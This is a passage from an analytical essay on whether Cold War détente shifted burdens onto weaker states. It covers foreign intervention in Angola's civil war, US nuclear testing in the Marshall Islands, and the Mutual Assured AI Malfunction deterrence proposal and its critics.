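In January 1975 Portugal and the three movements signed the Alvor Agreement, which provided for a coalition government, elections by October and independence on 11 November. The same month the 40 Committee, the White House group that oversaw covert operations, approved $300,000 for the FNLA. In March large shipments of Soviet arms began to reach the MPLA, and the two movements started fighting around Luanda. Americans later argued about whether the United States or the Soviet Union had intervened first. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings published as *U.S. Involvement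 in Civil War in Angola* (1976), Kissinger began his account with Soviet shipments in the autumn of 1974. Senator Dick Clark, the subcommittee's chairman, pointed to the $300,000 and compared the question to the chicken and the egg.

By mid-July the MPLA had driven both rivals out of Luanda. Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire's president, threatened to abandon the FNLA unless the United States gave a "concrete demonstration" of its commitment. President Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon, approved a covert programme code-named IAFEATURE. Robb puts its budget at $6 million at first and $25 million by August. The 40 Committee barred the CIA from operating inside Angola, so the agency sent arms through Zaire and tried to recruit mercenaries.

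The minutes of a 20 August meeting, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975), show how far Washington meant to go. CIA director William Colby outlined a minimal effort, a sustained one and an all-out attempt to win the war. Kissinger dismissed the first as inadequate and doubted that Colby could be serious about the last. "Anything's better than a MPLA victory," he said, and later, "We don't need a total victory." This fits Anderson's account of competitive intervention, except that the officials worried about money and leaks rather than a clash with Moscow.

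In October South African troops crossed into Angola from Namibia, which South Africa then ruled, to support the MPLA's opponents. Weapons and Warfare's *Beginning of the End* puts the force at perhaps 2,000 combat troops. South Africa had its own reason to fight, since it feared that an unfriendly government in Luanda would help guerrillas in Namibia. The National Security Council's *Response to NSSM 224*, an American policy study from June 1975, noted this fear but found no sign that South Africa was planning to act.

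Kissinger told the Senate that the United States had not known in advance about South Africa's invasion and had not cooperated with it militarily. South Africa's defence minister told parliament that his country had invaded with American "approval and knowledge" (*Henry Kissinger's Angola*, Africa Is a Country, 2023). The evidence favours the minister's version. Joseph Sisco, a senior aide to Kissinger, conceded that the administration "certainly did not discourage" the South Africans, and the historian Piero Gleijeses found signs that the CIA had helped them move arms to the front.

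Fidel Castro decided on 4 November to send Cuban troops, and the first 652 left three days later, according to a talk by Gleijeses reported in The Militant. On 11 November the MPLA declared itself the government of independent Angola. The FNLA and UNITA proclaimed a rival government.

On 19 December the Senate voted 54 to 22 for an amendment by Senator John Tunney to cut off covert American aid, and the House agreed in January. The amendment applied to only one defence budget, but a broader ban, the Clark Amendment, became law in June 1976 and lasted until Congress repealed it in 1985. By the end of February 1976 Roberto had fled to Zaire and Savimbi had retreated into the bush, and by April the last South African troops were back in Namibia.

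| Outside power | Side it backed | Money and arms, 1975–76 | Personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | MPLA | Nearly $200 million, by Kissinger's figure; Papp cites estimates above $300 million | About 400 advisers |
| Cuba | MPLA | Training and a little money | 11,000 troops by January 1976, and 30,000 to 40,000 at the peak |
| United States | FNLA and UNITA | Robb: $25 million by August 1975; Papp: $60 million in all | No troops |
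| South Africa | UNITA and FNLA | Military equipment, value unknown | Perhaps 2,000 combat troops |

By any of these estimates, the Soviet Union spent several times as much as the United States. Kissinger pointed out that nearly $200 million equalled all the military aid sub-Saharan Africa received in 1974.

### Did détente make intervention look safe?

The argument for blaming détente is that both superpowers valued their new relationship, so each could assume that the other would not abandon it over a distant African country, and that meddling there would carry little risk. Some of the record supports this. Kissinger told Ford in early 1976 that the Kremlin wanted to keep détente but didn't believe Washington would abandon it over Angola. Papp found that the Soviet press sometimes warned that the war could spread, but more often seemed confident that it would stay in southern Africa. American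 officials were not very frightened either. Late in 1975 the 40 Committee discussed a raid to destroy Soviet MiG fighters based in Congo. Kissinger did worry about a major confrontation with Moscow, but he expected it to come from an American attempt to overthrow Castro in Cuba.

So both governments probably saw Angola as a place where they could compete without much risk of a superpower war, though not necessarily because of détente. North Vietnam had captured Saigon in April 1975, and few Americans wanted another distant war. Papp thinks growing American opposition to any large role in Angola was an important source of Moscow's confidence. If that is right, the Soviets felt safe because of Vietnam and might have felt just as safe without détente.

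A pause in the Soviet airlift in December 1975 helps to separate these explanations. On 9 December, Ford formally proposed that all foreign powers stop intervening and sending arms. The airlift paused that day and resumed on 24 December, five days after the Senate vote. Kissinger believed that the vote had removed Moscow's reason for caution. Détente had hardly changed in those two weeks, so it can't explain why the flights resumed, but a change in what Moscow expected Congress to allow could. Kissinger was not a neutral witness, since he was blaming Congress for the defeat, and the timing alone doesn't show what Soviet leaders were thinking.

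The Cuban evidence is even harder to fit to the claim. *Secret Cuban Documents on History of Africa Involvement* (National Security Archive, 2002) summarises what Gleijeses found in closed Cuban archives, which he gained access to through more than six years of research trips. Castro sent troops in response to the South African invasion and did not inform Moscow, although many Americans assumed he was acting on Soviet orders. Cuba deployed its troops without Soviet help for the first two months, and in January 1976 the Soviet ambassador offered only ten charter flights.

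Gleijeses (Oxford University Press, 2016) adds that Brezhnev opposed Castro's policy and refused for those two months to help transport the troops, because he was focused on détente with the United States. Here détente restrained a superpower, contrary to the claim. The troops who decided the war came from a smaller state that had not signed the Basic Principles. By sending them, Castro also gave up a chance at normal relations with Washington, which he had been pursuing in secret talks.

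The Cuban government chose which archives to open and to whom, so this evidence may be selective. But the CIA, which had no wish to flatter Castro, also concluded years later that the intervention had been "a unilateral Cuban operation designed in great haste". Moscow did not start the intervention, but its support soon allowed Cuba to mount a much larger one. Kissinger counted at least 46 flights by Soviet military transports carrying equipment to Luanda and Congo, and Cuba could not have sustained an army of that size without Soviet weapons.

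The war also had local causes. The three movements had different regional and ethnic bases and had been rivals for years, and Portugal left without handing power to any agreed government. Some fighting was likely whatever the superpowers did. African governments also asked for help. In April 1975 President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia urged Ford to support the FNLA and UNITA, hoping to force the MPLA to share power. In January 1976 Kaunda told other African leaders that the superpowers were proclaiming the end of the Cold War between themselves while "sowing the seeds of discord in Africa". Kaunda, the leader of a weaker state, was making almost exactly the claim about cost shifting, though he had asked one of those superpowers to get involved.

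Outside arms turned a local struggle into a much bigger war, and the superpowers sent them mainly because of their rivalry. The Ford Presidential Library's *Talking Points for Secretary Kissinger* (1975), prepared for a meeting in June, describes American interests in Angola as "important but by no means vital" and puts American investment there at $400 million, of which $300 million belonged to Gulf Oil. Sisco thought Angola was not important enough to justify escalation. Kissinger told his staff that the United States cared because the Soviets had intervened 8,000 miles from home and turned the third-largest faction into the largest. Détente had not lowered this kind of stake, which existed only because the other power was involved.

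Intervening in Angola also had worse consequences than either government had expected. Ronald Reagan, who challenged Ford for the Republican nomination in 1976, and Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate, both used the war to attack détente, and Ford banned his campaign staff from using the word "détente". Robb argues that infighting in the administration and election politics did as much as Soviet conduct to end the policy. Even so, a small war in a country where neither power had vital interests had damaged their relationship.

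### The Ogaden war, 1977–78

The next big intervention in Africa provides a comparison, because détente was weaker by then. In July 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a mostly ethnic Somali region of Ethiopia. The Soviet Union had long armed Somalia, but it changed sides and flew large quantities of weapons to Ethiopia. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Fidel's African Adventures*, 16,000 Cuban troops followed from late 1977. The Somali army retreated in March 1978.

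The Soviets became bolder as détente weakened, which suggests that détente was not what made such operations attractive. This time, in Ethiopia, they worked closely with Cuba from the start. Moscow may still have counted on American inaction, and Washington was indeed unwilling to arm Somalia while it was occupying Ethiopian territory. But that had more to do with Somalia's invasion and the memory of Vietnam than with any agreement between the superpowers. The intervention was also limited. Moscow assured Washington that Ethiopian forces would not cross into Somalia, and they stopped at the border.

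American critics saw the Ogaden war as proof that the Soviets were exploiting détente. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* lists it among the Soviet advances that led President Carter to rebuke Moscow in a speech at Annapolis in June 1978. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that the strategic arms limitation talks lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden.

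### How the foreign armies left

Détente was over by 1980, but foreign involvement in the Angolan war grew. South African forces repeatedly invaded the south to attack Namibian guerrillas and support UNITA. The Soviet Union supplied the MPLA government with tanks and aircraft, and the Cuban force grew to about 50,000. After Congress repealed the Clark Amendment in 1985, the Reagan administration began arming UNITA, including with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. This pattern suggests that the weapons kept coming because of superpower rivalry more than stability.

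A settlement came in 1988. South African and UNITA forces had failed to take the town of Cuito Cuanavale, and Castro had sent reinforcements towards the Namibian border, so a wider war would have harmed every side. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving quickly. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on foreign commitments, and Soviet officials encouraged their allies to settle while an American diplomat, Chester Crocker, led the negotiations.

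On 22 December 1988, Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an agreement in New York under which South Africa would let Namibia become independent through a United Nations plan and Cuba would withdraw its troops from Angola in stages over 27 months. Namibia became independent in March 1990, and the last Cuban soldiers left in May 1991, slightly ahead of schedule.

Better relations between the superpowers were only one reason for the New York agreement. South Africa was under economic sanctions and its white public was tired of losing conscripts, while Castro wanted to leave Angola in a way that looked like success. The agreement did nothing to settle the civil war. UNITA was not a party to it, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on arming opposite sides for more than two years.

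They stopped after the Bicesse Accords of May 1991, which the MPLA government and UNITA signed in Portugal. Portuguese diplomats mediated with American and Soviet help. The accords provided for a ceasefire, a single national army, an end to foreign arms supplies and Angola's first elections.

### War without superpower patrons

Angolans voted in September 1992. The MPLA won a majority in parliament, and its leader, José Eduardo dos Santos, finished well ahead of Savimbi in the presidential election but fell just short of the majority needed to avoid a runoff. The United Nations judged the vote generally free and fair, but Savimbi called it fraudulent and went back to war the following month. Neither army had fully disarmed, and the United Nations had sent only a few hundred military observers to a country nearly twice the size of Texas.

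By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and in 1993 the United States recognised the MPLA government it had opposed for years. Both sides found other ways to pay for the war. The government had oil, and UNITA controlled diamond fields that by common estimates earned it more than $3 billion during the 1990s. Both bought surplus weapons cheaply from the former Soviet bloc. A peace agreement in 1994 reduced the fighting for four years, but full-scale war returned in 1998. Government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002, and the two sides signed a ceasefire in April.

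Nobody kept a reliable count of the dead. Estimates for the whole war, including deaths from hunger and disease, usually run from about 500,000 to more than a million. Angola had only about six million people when the war began, according to The Robert MacNeil Report's *Angola*. By 2002 about four million Angolans, perhaps a third of the population by then, had fled to other parts of the country, and several hundred thousand had gone abroad. Landmines maimed an estimated 60,000 to nearly 90,000 people, and they kept killing and injuring people long after the ceasefire.

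The timing of the deaths doesn't fit a simple version of the claim. A common estimate is that the fighting of 1992–94 killed 300,000 people, which would be 60% of the lowest estimate for the whole war and 30% of a total of one million. No superpower was backing either side during those two or so years. The earlier patrons still bear some responsibility because they had trained and equipped both armies for more than fifteen years, but by then the war could continue without them.

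The détente of the 1970s and the thaw of the late 1980s had opposite effects on foreign involvement in Angola because the superpowers' interest in the country had changed. In 1972 they agreed on rules of conduct without giving up their ambitions in Africa, and three years later each still cared who governed Angola because the other did. By 1988 Gorbachev no longer thought the country was worth the expense, and Washington could get the Cubans out through negotiation. But with less at stake, few governments cared enough about Angola to pay for a serious peacekeeping force when the war resumed in 1992.

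## Nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands

A weapons programme can harm a weaker people even without a war. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a group of low coral atolls in the Pacific about halfway between Hawaii and Australia. *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), puts their combined yield at about 108.5 megatons, equivalent to one Hiroshima bomb a day for nearly twenty years. The Marshallese clearly bore part of the burden of American security. Whether they bore it because the superpowers' relationship was stable depends mostly on the timing of the tests.

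### Why the United States chose the islands

American forces captured the Marshall Islands from Japan in 1944. After the war, the US Navy wanted to test atomic bombs on ships. It needed a sheltered lagoon under American control, within range of a bomber base and far from large populations, and Bikini Atoll met those conditions. On 24 January 1946 the government declared Bikini its "final choice". It then asked the islanders to leave for a while, for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars", so any consent they gave came after the decision had been made.

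Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, doubted that the tests were necessary. He wrote to President Truman in May 1946 that laboratory methods could provide more useful information. The first two bombs exploded at Bikini that July.

In April 1947 the islands became part of a UN trust territory. The United States governed it on behalf of its inhabitants and had a duty to protect the health and rights of the Marshallese. But the Security Council classed the territory as "strategic", which let the United States build bases and close off areas. This status also left final supervision to the Council itself, where the United States had a veto.

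The navy had moved 167 Bikinians to Rongerik, a smaller atoll, where they came close to starving. In 1948 it moved them to Kwajalein and then to Kili, an island that has no lagoon for fishing and is less than half the size of Bikini. The US government announced in 1968 that Bikini was habitable again, and some families went back. Scientists later found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies, and the families had to leave again in 1978.

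According to the Marshallese government, the people of Enewetak Atoll, where 44 of the 67 tests took place, expected to be away for three to five years. They returned in 1980, but those from the island of Enjebi still cannot live on it.

### The Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how part of the lithium fuel would react. The blast turned coral into radioactive ash, which the wind carried east to inhabited atolls, including Rongelap, some 150 kilometres away, where children played in it as if it were snow.

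American officials took two to three days to evacuate Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrōk. They never evacuated Ailuk, although they knew people there would receive more radiation than the permitted limit. OHCHR quotes their reasoning that the effort seemed "too great" compared with the potential health risks.

Radiation sickness usually begins at an absorbed dose of around 1 gray, and 4 grays kill about half of those who get no treatment. By most estimates, people on Rongelap received a little under 2 grays before the evacuation, more than 1,500 times the yearly limit that the US Department of Energy now applies in the islands. Their thyroids received several times as much, because the thyroid collects radioactive iodine from food and water. Small children received the highest thyroid doses.

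Many people on Rongelap vomited and suffered skin burns, and thyroid disease later became common there. The wider effects are harder to measure. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports 30 thyroid cancers diagnosed in a screening of 3,709 Marshallese who had been alive before Bravo, about 60% of the survivors. Some of these cancers would have occurred anyway, and screening also finds small tumours that would never have caused symptoms.

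Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout from all the tests would eventually cause about 170 cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese, who would otherwise have had about 10,600. This is a 1.6% increase overall, but the researchers attributed more than half of all cancers among the people on Rongelap and Ailinginae during Bravo to fallout. Cancer counts also exclude other harms, such as the loss of land and the poor diet of people who gave up local food because they feared contamination or had nowhere to grow it.

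In 1957 the American government declared Rongelap "perfectly safe" and let its people return, noting that they would provide valuable data on radiation in human beings. A year earlier Merril Eisenbud, a senior health official at the Atomic Energy Commission, had reportedly said of the Marshallese that "these people are more like us than mice". The islanders came to distrust the government's assurances, and in 1985 they asked for help to leave. The environmental group Greenpeace moved them on its ship *Rainbow Warrior*.

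The trusteeship allowed the Marshallese to petition the UN Trusteeship Council, and in May 1954 they asked it to stop the tests or, if that was impossible, to insist on every precaution. The United States carried out another test the following week. In July its representative told the council that everyone exposed was "now restored to health", and that the United States could not have carried out some of the experiments with less danger anywhere else under its jurisdiction. The council accepted this and recommended precautions. Britain and France, both council members, later tested weapons in the Pacific too. A second petition in 1956 got much the same response, and the United States carried out 49 of its 67 tests in the islands after it.

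### What Washington paid

The Marshall Islands became a sovereign state in 1986 under the Compact of Free Association, a treaty that gives the United States control over the country's defence in return for aid. In section 177 of the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for the tests. A separate agreement created a $150 million trust fund as "the full settlement of all claims, past, present and future". American courts have since dismissed Marshallese lawsuits based on that clause.

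The two governments fixed the size of the fund before anyone had put a value on the damage. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the islands later assessed claims at more than $2.3 billion. Even if the whole fund had gone to claimants, it would have covered about 6.5% of that. The Tribunal paid each claimant a share, and none has received the full amount.

The US government reports having given the affected communities about $850 million in all, including payments before 1986. That is little more than a third of the Tribunal's assessment. Some money was also wasted. In 2017 the US Interior Department gave up control of a resettlement fund for the Bikini islanders that held about $59 million, and local leaders had spent nearly all of it by early 2023. PINA's *Trump-era officials under fire as nuclear fund for Bikini islanders is squandered* (2023) reports the criticism that followed.

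The settlement allows the Marshall Islands to ask for more compensation if newly discovered injuries make it "manifestly inadequate". The government did so in 2000, citing newly declassified documents. The State Department advised in 2004 that the request did not meet the criteria, and Congress has never acted on it. Washington can reasonably argue that a sovereign government signed a final settlement and that voters approved it. But the Marshall Islands were still under American rule during the negotiations, and the Americans held much of the evidence about the damage. OHCHR concludes that international law does not necessarily rule out further reparations.

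A renewed Compact, in effect since May 2024, promises the Marshall Islands about $2.3 billion over 20 years. The sum is close to the Tribunal's total, but it is general aid and leaves the 1986 settlement unchanged. The provisions specific to the tests are $5 million for a museum and research centre and $10 million to make old documents easier to use. Many American legislators supported the renewal as a way of keeping China out of the region. Great-power rivalry brought the tests to the islands, but it may now give the Marshallese some bargaining power, which a deep détente between Washington and Beijing could weaken.

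American citizens have done better, though not well. Karim (2026), in *Survivors, Experts Call for Inclusive, Community-Centered Nuclear Justice at UN Forum*, quotes Mary Dickson, who lived downwind of the Nevada test site, complaining of "the burden placed on the victims to prove their suffering is real". But since 1990 many people in her position have been able to claim a fixed payment, which the federal government pays in full. The US Senate voted in 2023 to widen that scheme but left out the Marshallese (PINA, *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan*, 2023).

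### Where other powers tested

| Tester | Place | Years | Tests | Who governed the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Marshall Islands | 1946–58 | 67 | United States, as UN trustee |
| United States | Nevada | 1951–92 | 928 | United States |
| Soviet Union | Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | 1949–89 | 456 | Soviet Union |
| Britain | Australia | 1952–57 | 12 | Australia, which agreed |
| Britain | Kiritimati and Malden, now in Kiribati | 1957–58 | 9 | Britain, as a colony |
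| France | Algeria | 1960–66 | 17 | France, then independent Algeria from July 1962 |
| France | French Polynesia | 1966–96 | 193 | France |
| China | Lop Nur, Xinjiang | 1964–96 | 45 | China |

The victims' lack of power explains the choice of nuclear test sites better than their nationality does. Every country that tested nuclear weapons looked for land that it controlled or could borrow from a friendly government, where few people lived and those who did had little political influence. Some sites were in colonies and others were in remote parts of the testing country itself. The Soviet Union exposed its own citizens in Kazakhstan, where authorities later estimated that about 1.5 million people had been affected, around a hundred times the population of the Marshall Islands in the 1950s.

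The nationality of the people nearby still affected where the United States tested its biggest bombs. The largest above-ground explosion in Nevada was 74 kilotons, and Bravo was about 200 times more powerful. People in Utah and Nevada also breathed fallout, but their government tested its hydrogen bombs in the Pacific.

Australia's government agreed to the British tests, but the Aboriginal people who lived around the sites had no say. People in Ukraine could similarly have no say in the military AI tests that their government invites foreign companies to run there. France had to negotiate to keep using its test sites in the Algerian desert. The Evian Accords, which ended the independence war in 1962, let it use them for five more years, and France carried out 11 of its 17 tests there after independence.

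France then moved its testing to Polynesia, where it carried out 41 atmospheric tests between 1966 and 1974. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* compared 395 people who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not. It found no clear link between radiation dose and cancer, and its models attributed 2.3% of the population's lifetime risk of thyroid cancer to the tests. The fallout also spread widely. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* (Drozdovitch, de Vathaire and Bouville, 2021) compared measurements from Polynesia with readings of air and cow's milk elsewhere in Oceania, South America and Africa.

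### Arms race or détente?

Stability could not have caused the harm in the Marshall Islands, because the tests there ended before the superpowers' relationship became stable. In the early 1950s both sides were racing to build hydrogen bombs. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device at Enewetak in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later. Bravo, the next American step, tested a design that engineers could turn into a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry.

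Testing also rose and fell with Cold War tension. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, which ended the explosions in the Marshall Islands. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed, and in 1962 it exploded 24 devices near Kiritimati, an island Britain let it use. It avoided the Marshall Islands partly because testing in a UN trust territory had become embarrassing, so the petitions may have had some effect after all.

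The timing of the tests supports a weaker version of the claim. About half of the 67 tests took place in 1958, when the weapons laboratories wanted results before a possible halt. The prospect of an agreement may therefore have added to the burden for a few months, although the laboratories would probably have carried out many of the same tests later if they had not expected a halt.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was one of the first products of détente. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis and agreed not to test in the atmosphere, in space or under water. The Bravo test had helped bring about the treaty. Its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, killing one of them, and protests against testing spread around the world. The treaty allowed underground tests, and both superpowers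 carried out more tests after it than before, but they set off nearly all of them on their own territory and released far less fallout. Here détente reduced a burden on other countries, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But the treaty gave past victims nothing, and whether a general benefit of this kind cancels their complaint is a separate question.

France and China refused to sign. China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, tested in the atmosphere until 1980, and France did so until 1974. The French case best supports the claim. By the late 1950s French leaders doubted that Washington would risk New York to save Paris, which was Snyder's problem from an American ally's point of view. If the superpowers' growing vulnerability to each other drove France to build its own bomb, then Algerians and Polynesians bore a cost of the nuclear balance.

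This probably explains part of the French programme, but only part. French governments began serious work on a bomb in the mid-1950s, before that balance was secure. They also wanted prestige, worried about a rearmed Germany and resented American pressure over Suez in 1956. There is also little reason to think that the 1963 treaty increased French testing, because President Charles de Gaulle wanted a hydrogen bomb with or without it.

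### What Pacific states did for themselves

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over fallout from its nuclear tests in Polynesia. Fiji, independent for less than three years, asked to join them. In June the court told France to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on Australia or New Zealand while it considered the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, sent no lawyers and tested again that year and the next. New Zealand sent two frigates to the test area in protest.

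In 1974 French leaders announced that they would move their tests underground. The court ruled that December, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. It did not rule on whether atmospheric testing was lawful. The applicants still got most of what they wanted, since France carried out no more atmospheric tests, although public protest probably contributed as much to that as the lawsuit did.

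While France continued underground tests in Polynesia, Pacific governments negotiated their own treaty. The Treaty of Rarotonga, which bans nuclear weapons and testing from a large part of the South Pacific, opened for signature on 6 August 1985 and took effect on 11 December 1986, according to Islands Business' *Pacific marks 40 years of nuclear-free treaty*. A month before the signing, French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour as it prepared to sail to the French test site, killing a photographer. The treaty couldn't bind France, which tested until January 1996 and did not sign the protocols for outside powers until two months later. The treaty also lets each member decide whether to admit nuclear-armed ships, a concession to Australia's alliance with the United States.

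None of this depended on good relations between the superpowers, since the region's governments negotiated the treaty during one of the tenser periods of the Cold War, partly under pressure from their own citizens. The Marshall Islands, still under American trusteeship in 1985, stayed outside the treaty for four decades before signing it on 6 August 2026. A month earlier, Tonga had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground explosions. This completed that treaty's coverage of the Pacific region, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*. The test-ban treaty is not yet in force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

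The Marshallese claims remain unpaid. On 1 October 2026 the UN human rights office gave the Human Rights Council a new report urging Washington to declassify its records on the tests and radiation exposure. It also suggested that the UN consider an apology through the Trusteeship Council, which had allowed the tests to continue. Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) reports that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council and did not take part. Six days later the council adopted by consensus a resolution that Samoa had presented for a group of Pacific states. According to PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026), the resolution asks for continued technical help for the Marshall Islands, which falls far short of compensation.

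The UN General Assembly also voted that October on a resolution calling for assistance to survivors of nuclear testing. Islands Business' *The spirit of the Rarotonga Treaty* reports that the United States, Britain and France voted against it, as did their rivals Russia and North Korea. All five have tested nuclear weapons, and a general duty to help survivors could be expensive for them.

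## A proposal for deterrence: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands grew out of an arms race. The best-known proposal for preventing a similar race over AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The regime is still a theory, so most of its effects on weaker states have to be inferred.

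### How the proposal works

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. In their view, no promise to use the technology peacefully would reassure those rivals.

A lead of a few months would not normally matter much, but it could in what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, where AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Progress might then become so fast that other countries could not catch up with one that was slightly ahead. The leading country might also lose control of what it had built, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja think even its allies would be right to worry.

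Rivals would therefore want to stop such a project, and at present a powerful state probably could. The most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. The proposal arranges the possible attacks as a ladder:

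1. Spies find out how far the rival's project has got.
2. Saboteurs secretly interfere with it, for example by degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centres, or the power and cooling they depend on.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the data centres. The authors treat this as a last resort.
5. The dispute spreads beyond AI, and states threaten each other's other assets.

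Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed measures to keep rivals from escalating to war. The rivals would discuss in advance which projects they would consider intolerable. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a race. Inspections, some assisted by AI, would help each side distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary cloud service.

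The name echoes "mutual assured destruction", but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the rival's project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why this difference matters. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth trying only if the prize is larger than a certain threshold:

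threshold = (own cost + (1 − p) × destruction) ÷ p

Here p is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and destruction is the loss the attacker suffers if it doesn't. Suppose the attacker's cost is 10 and the destruction is 1,000 (both numbers are invented). If p is 90%, the prize has to exceed about 122 to justify a strike. If p is 10%, it has to exceed 9,100. A second-strike capability pushes p towards zero, which makes waiting safe. The model assumes that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches humans at most mental tasks) would have no means of retaliating, so waiting is not safe in that race.

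This weakens the case that MAIM would bring strategic stability. MAIM might bring arms-race stability, since neither side could gain much by racing. But it would create crisis instability, because each side would have a reason to attack first whenever the other seemed close to success.

Deterrence is one of the paper's three parts. The second, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, and AI companies would protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The third part, competitiveness, is based on the assumption that states will keep competing as usual. It includes making more chips in the United States, which now depends heavily on Taiwan, and securing a supply of military drones.

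### Objections and replies

A state has to know how far along a rival's AI project is to sabotage it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that Washington or Beijing could know this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, at any of a dozen or more laboratories, and spying to monitor a project looks the same as spying to copy it. A government might miss a breakthrough and end up dominated by its rival, or start a war because it mistook chips stockpiled for a cloud service for a bid for dominance.

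Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react. Their reply is only partly convincing. Governments would misjudge each other in any race, but under MAIM they would have promised to act on those judgements, so a false alarm could do more damage.

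Another objection is that nobody knows where the red lines are. A nuclear launch is unmistakable. But AI improves in small steps, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, so a country could approach superintelligence without taking any step that seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would be a clear enough line, because a huge fleet of AI systems would be designing the next generation by themselves. They add that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested how destructive it would have to be.

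The point about vagueness is good, and the line has since become harder to identify. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of self-improvement may already have begun, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to AI engineering. While people still direct part of the work, a rival would have to decide how much automation is too much.

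Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that the victim could rebuild, spread its training across many sites or move underground. If the attack succeeded, the victim might retaliate, and the threat of sabotage is hard to believe if carrying it out risks nuclear war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND also argue that abandoning a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. The threat therefore gives a determined state little reason to stop.

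In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against such a state. Protecting a project takes money and time, which would slow it down, and small attacks would show how seriously other countries took the matter. But protection could also make a crisis worse. If projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, but they think either might do so to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

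In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney makes a rough estimate of 70% for the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. This result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. These are one researcher's judgements, but Delaney takes the idea seriously and still thinks it will probably not happen.

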